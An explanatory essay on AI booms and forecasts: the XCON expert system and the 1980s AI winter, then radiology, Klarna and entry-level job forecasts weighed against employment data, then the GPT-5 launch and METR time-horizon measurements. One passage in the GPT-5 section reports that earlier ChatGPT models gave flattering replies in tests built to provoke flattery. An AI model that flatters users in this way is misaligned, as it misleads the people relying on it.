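Accounts differ on how much money XCON saved DEC. One puts the savings at $40 million over six years, but the better-supported figures are annual. Haigh reports that DEC boasted of saving more than $40 million a year from XCON and a related system together, while Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives $25 million a year for XCON alone. These look like DEC's own estimates, and neither account explains how the company calculated them. Savings of tens of millions of dollars a year are still plausible, since DEC kept expanding the system and paying for its upkeep.

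### Brittleness and upkeep

Expert systems were brittle, meaning they failed badly at or beyond the edge of their knowledge, often without warning. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) explain in *Expert Systems* that the typical system concentrated on a single task, and that its rules often did not state the limits of what they covered. The toy system above would add a cabinet to an order even if the customer's computer room had no space for one, because it has no rules about rooms.

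XCON originally placed equipment in a straight line in a room of unlimited length, so it could not work out how long some cables needed to be. Handling floor plans took about 100 more rules. XCON also added every missing part to an order, as its designers had intended, until a factory manager complained that his plant preferred to assemble what it could and ask the customer about the rest.

Cyc was the most ambitious attempt to overcome the brittleness of expert systems. Doug Lenat, a former Stanford researcher, started it in the mid-1980s. He wanted to write down enough everyday knowledge for a program to learn the rest by reading, and estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc now has some 30 million rules, but it has not become the general reasoner he hoped for.

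XCON grew as it was corrected. A rewrite cut it to about 500 rules in 1980, but it had 850 by that December and 2,500 a few years later, when Stephen Polit of DEC described it in *R1 And Beyond*. By 1987 it had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). Each new VAX model or disk drive could make old rules wrong. Each rule also acted on facts that other rules had left behind, so a small correction could change which rule applied several steps later. XCON still performed well, but it had become so hard to modify that DEC developed a new programming language for its successor.

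Polit thought upkeep was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. The company then set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. By 1989, 59 technical staff maintained DEC's internal expert systems, including XCON.

XCON's savings could cover that cost. Even at $150,000 a year each, a generous assumption for the 1980s, the 59 specialists would have cost under $9 million a year, well below the lower estimate of the savings. Companies with smaller problems had to find similar specialists while the boom was pushing up their wages. Many had bought the software to replace scarce experts, but the specialists they now needed were also scarce.

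### Where the money went

In *Implications for AI Research*, Ted Senator (2026) gives around $1 billion as a typical estimate of commercial investment in 1985, without breaking it down. IBM, General Motors and other large firms built their own systems. Start-ups such as Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group sold shells and advice. Feigenbaum co-founded three companies, and John McDermott founded Carnegie Group.

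Developers wrote much of this software in Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. Two companies that grew out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp efficiently. Texas Instruments and Xerox also sold Lisp machines.

Governments joined in because of Japan, whose Fifth Generation project, begun in the early 1980s, brought together the state, universities and industry to build computers that could reason and converse in ordinary language by about 1992. In 1983 Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned that Japan might overtake the United States in computing. Feigenbaum called for an American programme on the scale of the space shuttle. Phillips (1999), in the MIT thesis *If It Works, It's Not AI*, calls the book's prose "inflationary" and says that the fears proved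 unfounded, but the book did direct money into AI research. Feigenbaum may well have believed his warning, but his companies also stood to benefit from it.

DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. The plan assumed that existing methods for expert systems, vision and language were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed faster computers. DARPA promised Congress military applications, and one of its showpieces was a vehicle that would drive itself across open country. Britain's Alvey programme and the European ESPRIT programme began in the same period.

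### The "Dark Ages" panel of 1984

In August 1984, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's annual conference in Austin, Texas, was beginning to resemble a trade show. Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, chaired a session on whether expectations had risen too high. The transcript appeared as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985).

McDermott described a worst-case scenario set five years ahead, which he said some people called the "AI Winter". The name played on "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke from a nuclear war would chill the planet. He did not think this scenario likely, "nor even a milder version of it". The table compares his worst case with what happened.

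| McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles "fail to roll" | DARPA abandoned the vehicle project at the end of 1987 and shifted towards high-speed numerical computing, but speech recognition progressed well |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan's government leaves computing at once | The project fell short of its goals but continued into the early 1990s |
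| Every start-up fails | Several closed in 1987 and 1988, but the four software firms named above survived until 1998 or later |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and other large companies lose interest | By 1989 instructors at Texas Instruments were teaching colleagues to use another company's tool, but IBM and DEC still saw expert systems as a way to sell computers |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | American funding fell sharply but did not disappear, and in South Korea it rose |
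| Researchers rename their projects | Many did |

The worst case McDermott described was closer to what happened than his own forecast. It had the direction of nearly every item right and mainly overstated how complete the failure would be.

The other speakers disagreed about what would cause a collapse. Roger Schank, also of Yale, thought the press hardly mattered. He worried about large companies that were staffing AI groups with people who had only read a book on the subject. He feared that these groups would disappoint and that company presidents would then complain to senior people at the Pentagon. Schank also admitted that he had contributed to the problem. Ten years earlier, when a colleague told him he was promising too much, he had replied that he could probably do it all in ten years, but he had not done so.

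Ronald Ohlander of DARPA correctly predicted a shake-out among the companies, but he expected government funding to hold steady or grow and saw no chance of a repeat of the 1970s speech-recognition cuts. DARPA's new head of computing research cut AI funding deeply after he arrived in 1987.

John McDermott argued that disappointed customers would simply become better informed. When someone in the audience asked for successful expert systems other than his own, he named several but could not say how much their owners used them or what they saved. The Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems*, an exhibition text from 1985 or 1986, puts the number in industrial use at several hundred but does not report whether they paid for themselves.

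A man from one of America's 50 largest companies said his group was already trying to drop the term "AI" and replace "expert systems" with "knowledge systems". McDermott listed this kind of renaming as part of a disaster, but it had begun while the boom was still growing.

### What collapsed and what survived

The Lisp machine makers were among the first to suffer. Companies such as Sun sold general-purpose workstations to far more customers, so they could improve their machines faster and charge less. Once these workstations ran Lisp well enough, few customers had reason to buy special hardware. DEC's experience with XCON had already suggested that expert systems might not need it. XCON took about 15 minutes per order on a VAX when its engine was written in Lisp, and tests indicated that an engine in another language would cut this to about a minute and a half.

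The software firms had a different problem. Customers who bought an empty shell still had to collect the knowledge to fill it, which was the expensive part of the job. Phillips interviewed many people from these firms and found that their academic founders often lacked business experience and confused selling a product with selling consultancy. The firms' tools also often didn't work with customers' existing computers. Haigh contrasts expert systems with relational databases, another academic idea that university-linked start-ups took to market at about the same time. Companies could put their records into a database without hiring experts in a new craft, and the database firm Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world.

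Use of expert systems kept growing after the suppliers began to fail. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now* (1990) reports several hundred medium and large systems in use at American companies, and several thousand smaller ones for purposes such as help desks and equipment repair. It describes the market as the healthiest in three years. Customers now wanted tools that ran on their mainframes, the large central computers that held their records, and suppliers of such tools did well.

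Cutter's readers were managers and developers of expert systems, so it had an incentive to be optimistic, and its forecasts were poor. It predicted sales of 7,000 medium-priced tools and 400 mainframe tools for 1989, but later estimated that companies had bought about 4,500 medium-priced tools and 237 mainframe tools, for some $52 million in total. Even so, its figures are hard to reconcile with a general abandonment of the technology at the end of the 1980s, although suppliers had built for a much larger market than existed.

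Use of the term "AI" declined more slowly than the companies did, but for longer. Haigh shows that mentions of "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" in English-language books fell steeply during the 1990s, and that by 2010 AI appeared less than a third as often as at its peak. Between 1995 and 2010, nobody received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work in AI.

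Much of the technology became part of other products. Oracle and other databases began running rules automatically when records changed. Inference's rule software influenced CLIPS, a tool that NASA developed in the mid-1980s. Researchers who wanted computers to learn from examples, including those working on neural networks, continued under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". Phillips took her title from an industry joke that nobody called a program AI once it worked.

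Even the failed showpiece projects had lasting benefits. DARPA's Navlab project at Carnegie Mellon laid foundations for later driverless vehicles, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. A DARPA-funded program for planning military transport went into use in 1991 and, by a widely repeated estimate, had by 1995 repaid everything the agency had spent on AI in 30 years. In 1984 B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University pointed out another benefit: a company analysing a job for an expert system might discover that it could summarise the whole job in 18 rules and didn't need the system.

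### Senator's lessons and the present boom

Senator draws three lessons from this history for the LLM boom. Researchers should be careful about their claims, designers should expect AI to be most useful as one component of a larger system, and companies should start from a business problem rather than a technology.

The advice about claims is sound, but the 1980s only partly support Senator's view that excitement caused the winter. DEC's managers were sceptical of XCON and, to John McDermott's surprise, remained cautious even after the prototype worked, so the program had to prove itself at each stage. But modest claims could not have protected Symbolics from cheaper workstations, and the federal budget cuts of the 1980s also reduced what DARPA could do. Researchers were also warned three years before the shake-out, when Drew McDermott urged them to discipline themselves and educate the public,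 but many of those in a position to listen were starting companies that needed investors.

Senator has the most evidence for his point about components. Rules survived inside databases, and customers in 1989 preferred tools that worked with their existing computers over separate AI machines. He adds that even a correct system may save little time if it handles a small part of someone's job. If a doctor spends a tenth of the day on diagnosis, a program that made it instantaneous would save at most that tenth.

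LLMs differ from expert systems in ways that weaken the comparison. An expert system shell came without knowledge, and adding it was the largest expense in building a system. An LLM comes with broad knowledge from its training text, so a customer can put it to some use within minutes. That knowledge is less reliable than a specialist's rules, its limits are just as unclear, and it is harder to correct. An engineer at DEC could find the rule behind a bad configuration and rewrite it, but an LLM, as Senator notes, stores what it has learned in a vast number of numerical weights that people can barely interpret.

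The hardware also differs. Lisp machines were a small product, bought mostly by research laboratories, and mass-market computers overtook them. The specialised chips for LLMs come from some of the richest companies in the world, above all Nvidia, and sell in very large numbers. Senator cites corporate AI investment of more than $252 billion in 2024, against his figure of $1 billion for 1985. Today's suppliers are therefore much less likely to lose to a cheaper general-purpose machine, but a disappointment would cost investors far more.

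XCON is a good example of starting from a business problem. DEC had a bottleneck, a manager responsible for it and a record of failed attempts before it considered using rules. The companies selling expert system shells started with a technology and looked for customers. ChatGPT is a large exception, because OpenAI released it without knowing what most people would use it for, and users worked that out themselves. Senator's advice is therefore more helpful to a company choosing its next project than to anyone predicting whether a new technology will find a market.

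## Forecasts that AI will replace workers, 2016 to 2026

Companies in the 1980s bought expert systems because they had too few specialists. By contrast, the best-known forecasts of the past ten years are that AI will make workers unnecessary. Three of them, about radiologists, customer service agents and junior office staff, were specific enough to test against later evidence.

### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

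In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images, were like the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because deep learning (neural networks with many layers) would obviously do better than they did within five years, or by 2021. In a longer version of the quotation printed by Inside Story, he adds, "It might be ten years", which would be 2026.

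Gans, an economist who was in the room, recalls that nobody on the stage objected and that he found the argument compelling himself. He now separates the prediction from the advice. Hinton had the expertise to judge whether software would learn to diagnose from images, but whether hospitals would then need fewer radiologists also depended on what else radiologists do, who pays for their work and who is liable for mistakes.

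The United States has more radiologists than when the forecast was made. The American College of Radiology reports growth of 17.3 per cent from 2014 to 2023. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* gives 12 per cent from 2010 to 2022, to 38,306. Because the population also grew, the number of radiologists per 100,000 Americans rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has grown by 55 per cent since the forecast, to more than 400, according to Lohr (2025) in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, but one prominent hospital group is weak evidence about the country as a whole.

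Radiologists' pay rose too. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* puts their average income at $520,000 in 2025, 48 per cent more than in 2015. Prices rose by about a third over the same period, so the real gain was about 11 per cent. Employers still can't find enough radiologists. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026, and that 1,470 of the adverts had been open for more than 60 days.

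### Why radiologists kept their jobs

For narrow tasks, the technical part of the forecast came true early. In 2017 the model CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models do one task on one kind of image. About 60 per cent of them are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. Works in Progress also reports that accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points when a model processes images from another hospital. Among models approved in 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38 per cent had been tested at only one.

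Radiology had already seen a similar gap between trials and practice. American regulators approved software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, after promising trials, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74 per cent of the country's mammograms. A study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software did 20 per cent more biopsies but did not detect more cancers. In 2018 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, stopped paying extra for its use.

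Rules and insurance slowed automation further. Medicare and Medicaid, its counterpart for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Standard malpractice contracts now often exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, because one faulty program could harm many patients at once.

Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. A commenter on the Works in Progress article objected that the remainder included meals, teaching and hands-on procedures, so the share must be higher for a radiologist who mainly reads scans. If software halved reading time, each radiologist could handle 22 per cent more cases at a 36 per cent share, or a third more at a 50 per cent share. Neither gain would be enough to cause mass redundancy, given that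 case loads grew by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025.

Reading scans faster can create demand for more of them. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity on CT scans rose by 98 per cent within a year. American hospitals made the same switch in the early 2000s, and scans per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008. Doctors ordered scans that had previously taken too long to be useful.

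Hinton told Lohr in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This explanation works for his prediction but less well for his advice to stop training radiologists, which made sense only if image analysis was nearly the whole job.

### Radiology AI in 2026

By early 2026 about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration were for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. These devices draft reports, move urgent scans up the queue and point out possible abnormalities. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford gives an example of why hospitals keep both the program and the radiologist. If a program finds 95 per cent of the nodules on lung scans, a radiologist finds 90 per cent and their mistakes are unrelated, the two together would miss only 0.5 per cent (0.05 × 0.10). In practice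 radiologists working with a program miss more than this, because they tend to trust the program when it is wrong or stop looking carefully when it finds nothing.

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received European clearance for a program that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist seeing them. European programmes normally have two readers for every mammogram, and Vara says that about 97 per cent are normal. The main study, of 463,094 women, found 17.6 per cent more cancers in the AI group, but The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that it tested AI as an aid to radiologists, who chose when to use it, rather than on its own.

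In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said he could replace "a great deal of radiologists" immediately if the rules changed. A San Diego radiologist replied that scans read only by AI would kill patients, as Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system* reports. Both men had a financial interest in their answers. For now, hospitals are buying AI to cope with the shortage of radiologists, according to a market report summarised in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026).

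Gans thinks the survival of radiologists should reassure other workers, since radiologists' jobs were clearly at risk. But licences, insurers and payment rules help protect radiologists, and few office workers have such protection. A company can, for example, put a chatbot on its customer service page without asking a regulator.

### Klarna's 700 agents

On 27 February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, had launched a month earlier and had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said customers were as satisfied as with human agents and resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and it expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. OpenAI used the same figures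 to advertise its product.

Klarna supplied all of these numbers. Fortune (2024) noted that the company had made steep losses and was reportedly considering a stock market listing. The numbers also imply that one human agent handles about 3,300 conversations a month, or one every three minutes of an eight-hour day, so either Klarna's agents handled several chats at once or many of the assistant's conversations were short and simple.

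The figure of 700 also measured work rather than job losses. Klarna had laid off about 700 employees in 2022, but it blamed inflation and economic uncertainty, The Next Web's *Klarna deepens automation fears* (2024) noted. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the chief executive, said on X that outsourcing firms employed the customer service agents and could move them to other clients. His post still painted a gloomy picture, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna's AI chatbot*.

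In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost, which had lowered quality. The company began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the assistant, though many headlines treated the change as proof that the experiment had failed. In November 2025, after listing its shares in New York, Klarna said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Its workforce had fallen from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907, mostly because it did not replace people who left.

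Klarna entered 2026 with a larger role for its AI assistant, about half its former staff and a renewed promise of human help. By the company's own count, its claim about the volume of work has held up reasonably well, but its chief executive's later account contradicted its claim that customers were just as well served.

### Dario Amodei and entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. This wording is the reporters' summary of what he said, and others have shortened it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), for example, includes only the loss of half the jobs and the five-year limit. The forecast period runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so nobody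 can yet call the forecast wrong. Even in 2030, the word "could" would make that harder to do.

Amodei repeated the figure of half in an essay in January 2026. He has since argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. In a podcast interview in early 2026, he said AI had taken over the core of radiologists' work and left them more time for patients. Radiology Business called this false, and radiologists criticised him heavily.

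Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI and jobs. Huang has since argued that people who predicted the end of radiology confused one task, reading scans, with the whole job. Both men sell AI, and a warning that it will do half of all junior office work also advertises it, although Amodei said he wanted governments to prepare. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist with less commercial interest in AI, considers a "job apocalypse" unlikely but expects entry-level work to suffer, according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026).

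### What the employment data show

Brynjolfsson bases his view on the most widely cited study of the question, which he wrote with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They use monthly records from ADP, which handles payroll for one in six American workers. They sort occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with, then compare employment in more and less exposed occupations within each age group.

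Their August 2026 revision, presented by Smith (2026) in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, finds no economy-wide job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations is about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap for young workers is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and comes mainly from reduced hiring.

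The 19 per cent is relative to the less exposed group. In an invented example, if both groups started with 100 workers and the less exposed group grew to 110 while the exposed group shrank to 89, the exposed group would be 19 per cent behind (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81), although it had lost only 11 per cent of its workers.

By the same measure the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it widened by four points in eleven months. At that pace it would be about 36 per cent in May 2030 and would reach Amodei's figure of 50 per cent in 2033. To reach 50 per cent by May 2030, it would have to widen nearly twice as fast. The comparison is rough because Amodei was talking about jobs lost, and the study measures one group against another.

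The authors do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Some of their results support that explanation. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for rising interest rates and remote work, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. However, it shrinks when they adjust for education, it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some of it began before generative AI was in wide use. Estimates that adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring also show a gap, but they now depend more on how the authors set up the calculation.

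Other American studies disagree. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) lists one that finds higher employment in sectors more exposed to AI, another that finds less hiring of young people after ChatGPT's release, and a third that finds no effect overall. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to study unemployment from June to August 2026. They expected any effect to be easiest to see in summer, when new graduates are looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

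Both results could be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a shop manager is missing from the exposed occupation in the payroll data, but the survey counts her as employed.

Evidence from outside the United States is also mixed. The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. This is close to the Stanford pattern, although French employment law is very different. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, 2026, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*). A weak job market for young people could therefore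 explain part of the apparent AI effect elsewhere.

### How a hiring gap differs from mass displacement

A company might have 100 employees aged 22 to 25, with 25 of each age. Every year 25 of them turn 26 and leave the age group, and the company hires 25 new 22-year-olds. If it then hires only 20 a year, the group shrinks by five each year and is a fifth smaller after four years, even though the company has dismissed nobody. The losses fall instead on applicants who would have been hired, most of whom never find out.

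In a mass displacement, dismissals would rise, older workers would also lose jobs, and total employment would fall. A hiring gap, by contrast, barely shows up in national figures. For example, if young workers in highly exposed occupations were 3 per cent of the workforce, a 19 per cent shortfall among them would reduce total employment by about 0.6 per cent. Lorica (2026), in *AI and the Job Market*, therefore advises people to watch hiring as well as layoffs.

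A hiring gap can still do lasting harm. In the Stanford study, employment grew among experienced workers whose jobs depend on knowledge gained through practice, and fell among young workers whose jobs depend on knowledge found in textbooks. People gain practical knowledge by doing junior jobs, so employers who hire too few juniors for several years may later run short of the experienced staff they now prefer.

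The gap could also be the first stage of wider job losses, because a company that learns to manage without new juniors may learn to manage without some of its existing staff. So far there is no evidence of that second step.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

The usual American count of layoffs caused by AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work. The firm adds up the job cuts that employers announce and records the reasons they give. In 2025 employers cited AI for about 55,000 of 1.2 million announced cuts, or under 5 per cent. Nobody checks these reasons, and the count leaves out unannounced cuts and jobs that companies stop filling.

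In mid-2026, Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had YouGov ask 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3 per cent said yes, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), and about 9 per cent said they had received a promotion related to AI. Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist, was surprised that so few had lost jobs.

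Three per cent of some 160 million American workers is nearly five million people. Employers attributed only about 70,000 job cuts to AI in their announcements from 2023 to 2025. The truth probably lies between these figures. Only about 38 people in the survey said yes, so a few careless answers would noticeably change the estimate, and dismissed workers can only guess at their employers' reasons. The survey also misses people who were never hired.

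Companies have good reasons to name AI when they cut staff, since investors prefer to hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that it hired too many people or is losing customers. When the payments company Block cut about 4,000 of its more than 10,000 jobs in February 2026 and gave AI as the reason, its shares rose by about a fifth. Block had employed fewer than 4,000 people at the end of 2019, so it may instead have been cutting staff it hired during the pandemic. In early 2026 the consultancy Oxford Economics said it suspected that some firms were presenting ordinary layoffs as good news by attributing them to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also said that some companies were blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

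Companies' official filings give some support to this suspicion. In 2025 New York State added a box to its layoff notice for employers to tick if automation had caused the cuts. Bloomberg reported that nearly a year later no employer had ticked it, although Amazon was among those filing notices. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had told staff in June 2025 that AI would reduce the number of office jobs. After the company announced 14,000 cuts that October, he said they were not really driven by AI, at least not yet.

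An empty box is weak evidence, however, since a company might also leave it empty to avoid bad publicity. AI can also contribute to a layoff without doing the dismissed person's work, for example when a company cuts its payroll to pay for data centres. Some companies do exaggerate AI's part in their layoffs, but the evidence does not show how many.

### How forecasts change decisions

Klarna froze hiring in December 2023, citing productivity gains from AI, about a month before its assistant went live worldwide. It was already using other AI tools, so the freeze may have been partly justified. But a manager who expects AI to do a job next year has a reason not to fill it now, and the drop in hiring will look the same in the statistics whether or not the software ever works.

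Surveys of medical students in four countries in the years after Hinton's remark found that between 38 and 56 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on radiology, and some American students ruled out the field because of it. The effect on the profession seems to have been small or brief. American hospitals offered about a third more radiology training places in 2025 than in 2010, and the specialty is now among the most competitive. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and closed the places, the present shortage would be much worse, because training takes five or six years.

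Computer science has lost students on a larger scale. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Over two years these programmes lost 18 per cent of their undergraduates and 27 per cent of their graduate students, as Business Standard (2026) reports in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*.

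The enrolment figures count students but don't show why they chose their subject, so they can't confirm the cause given in the headline. Forecasts that AI will replace programmers are one plausible reason. Young people may also be responding to the job market, since recent graduates are struggling to find junior programming jobs. Enrolment also fell after the dot-com crash of 2000, when people did not attribute the fall to AI. Graduate programmes depend heavily on foreign students, so tighter American visa policy probably explains part of the larger fall in graduate enrolment. Separating these causes would take surveys of students who considered the subject and chose another, or a comparison with countries that had the same forecasts but a healthier job market.

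If the forecasts about programmers turn out to be as wrong as the one about radiologists, employers will face a shortage of programmers because students stayed away from the field. Students who would have started in autumn 2026 would have graduated in 2030, and employers cannot quickly replace a missing year of graduates.

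## The disappointment of August 2025: GPT-5 and the report that 95 per cent of company pilots fail

Forecasts that AI will replace workers assume that the models will keep improving and that companies will find profitable uses for them. In August 2025 many people began to doubt both. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and many users hated it. On 18 August, Fortune published *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), which stated that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. By October, business journalists were asking whether a new AI winter had begun.

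### What OpenAI promised

Sam Altman had set very high expectations for GPT-5. He called GPT-4 "the dumbest model any of you will ever have to use again", and on a podcast shortly before the launch he compared GPT-5's development to the Manhattan Project, according to Windows Central. The night before the announcement he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station in *Star Wars* (Field, *GPT-5 failed the hype test*, 2025). The next day he said that using GPT-5 was like talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything" (Constellation Research, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models*, 2025).

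OpenAI's written announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), called the model "a significant leap in intelligence" and supported the claim with test scores. GPT-5 scored 94.6 per cent on a 2025 mathematics competition for American school students and 74.9 per cent on a set of real software bugs. With web search switched on, its answers were about 45 per cent less likely to contain a factual error than those of GPT-4o, previously ChatGPT's default model.

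Two details in the same announcement should have tempered Altman's claim about PhDs. On OpenAI's test of professional tasks from more than 40 occupations, GPT-5 matched or beat experts in only about half the cases. OpenAI also ran its tests with the model set to reason at length, which it described as the upper limit of what a ChatGPT user might experience, but most questions would go to a faster, weaker model.

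### A broken switch and a missing model

GPT-5 in ChatGPT combined a fast model that answered most questions, a slower one that worked through hard problems, and a program called a router that chose between them. On launch day the router broke for several hours, and some difficult questions went to the fast model. Users posted examples of GPT-5 failing at simple arithmetic and geography, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). Altman conceded that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" than it was. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's livestream had also shown incorrect performance charts, which Altman blamed on tired staff working late.

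OpenAI fixed the router quickly, but people were angrier that it had removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without warning on the day it launched GPT-5. Willison (2025) reports in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest among the complaints he read on Reddit. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes users who had treated it as a therapist, a friend or a romantic partner. Others had built their work routines around it. Altman promised the day after the launch that paying subscribers could have it back, and later called the sudden withdrawal a mistake, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over GPT-5 Rollout, Brings Back GPT-4o for Unhappy Users*.

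Some of these users may have missed GPT-4o's manner more than its ability. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter people less. In tests designed to provoke flattery, the share of flattering replies fell from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent, and OpenAI acknowledged that such changes can make users less satisfied.

People who judged GPT-5 on its abilities were kinder to it. Platformer found it clearly better than OpenAI's earlier models at coding and creative writing, and faster in many cases, though the same article described a record backlash from users. Its largest gains were in coding, which made less entertaining posts than factual errors such as wrong answers about geography. But William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Goldman that every earlier generation had been a massive jump and that "four to five was not noticeably better".

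Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". He said nobody honest could still believe that "pure scaling", meaning training ever-larger models on ever more data, would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most things people can. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Goldman that the capacity of single models had been levelling off for a year. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, answered such doubts by saying "our scaling laws still hold". According to Fortune (2025), Altman told reporters that OpenAI already had better models but lacked the computers to offer them widely. Nobody outside the company could check this claim, which suited a company that wanted to spend heavily on data centres.

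### How GPT-5 scored against the trend

A nonprofit that tests AI systems had a way to check whether progress was slowing. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers explain that they pay skilled professionals to do software tasks and record how long each one takes. They then run AI agents on the same tasks and fit a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the curve gives the agent's chance of success as

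$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *β* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR calls *h* the 50 per cent time horizon. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, and the agent itself usually finishes much faster than a person would. Greater reliability requires shorter tasks. With *β* = 1, for example, an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as *h*.

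METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two people could therefore test it on apparently similar work and reach opposite but well-founded opinions.

The newsletter Understanding AI lists GPT-5's horizon as about three hours, which probably reflects METR's later recalculation with a larger set of tasks. GPT-4 had managed about four minutes in March 2023. That is a 45-fold increase in 29 months, or a doubling roughly every five months. METR (2025) concluded at the time that progress might recently have been faster than the long-term trend.

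The improvement felt small because OpenAI had released it in stages. Its first reasoning model, o1, had already reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and stronger ones followed. Heavy users who had tried each of them were comparing GPT-5 with a model a few months old, whereas GPT-4 had come almost three years after GPT-3. People could take the number 5 to mean another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Altman had encouraged them to expect it.

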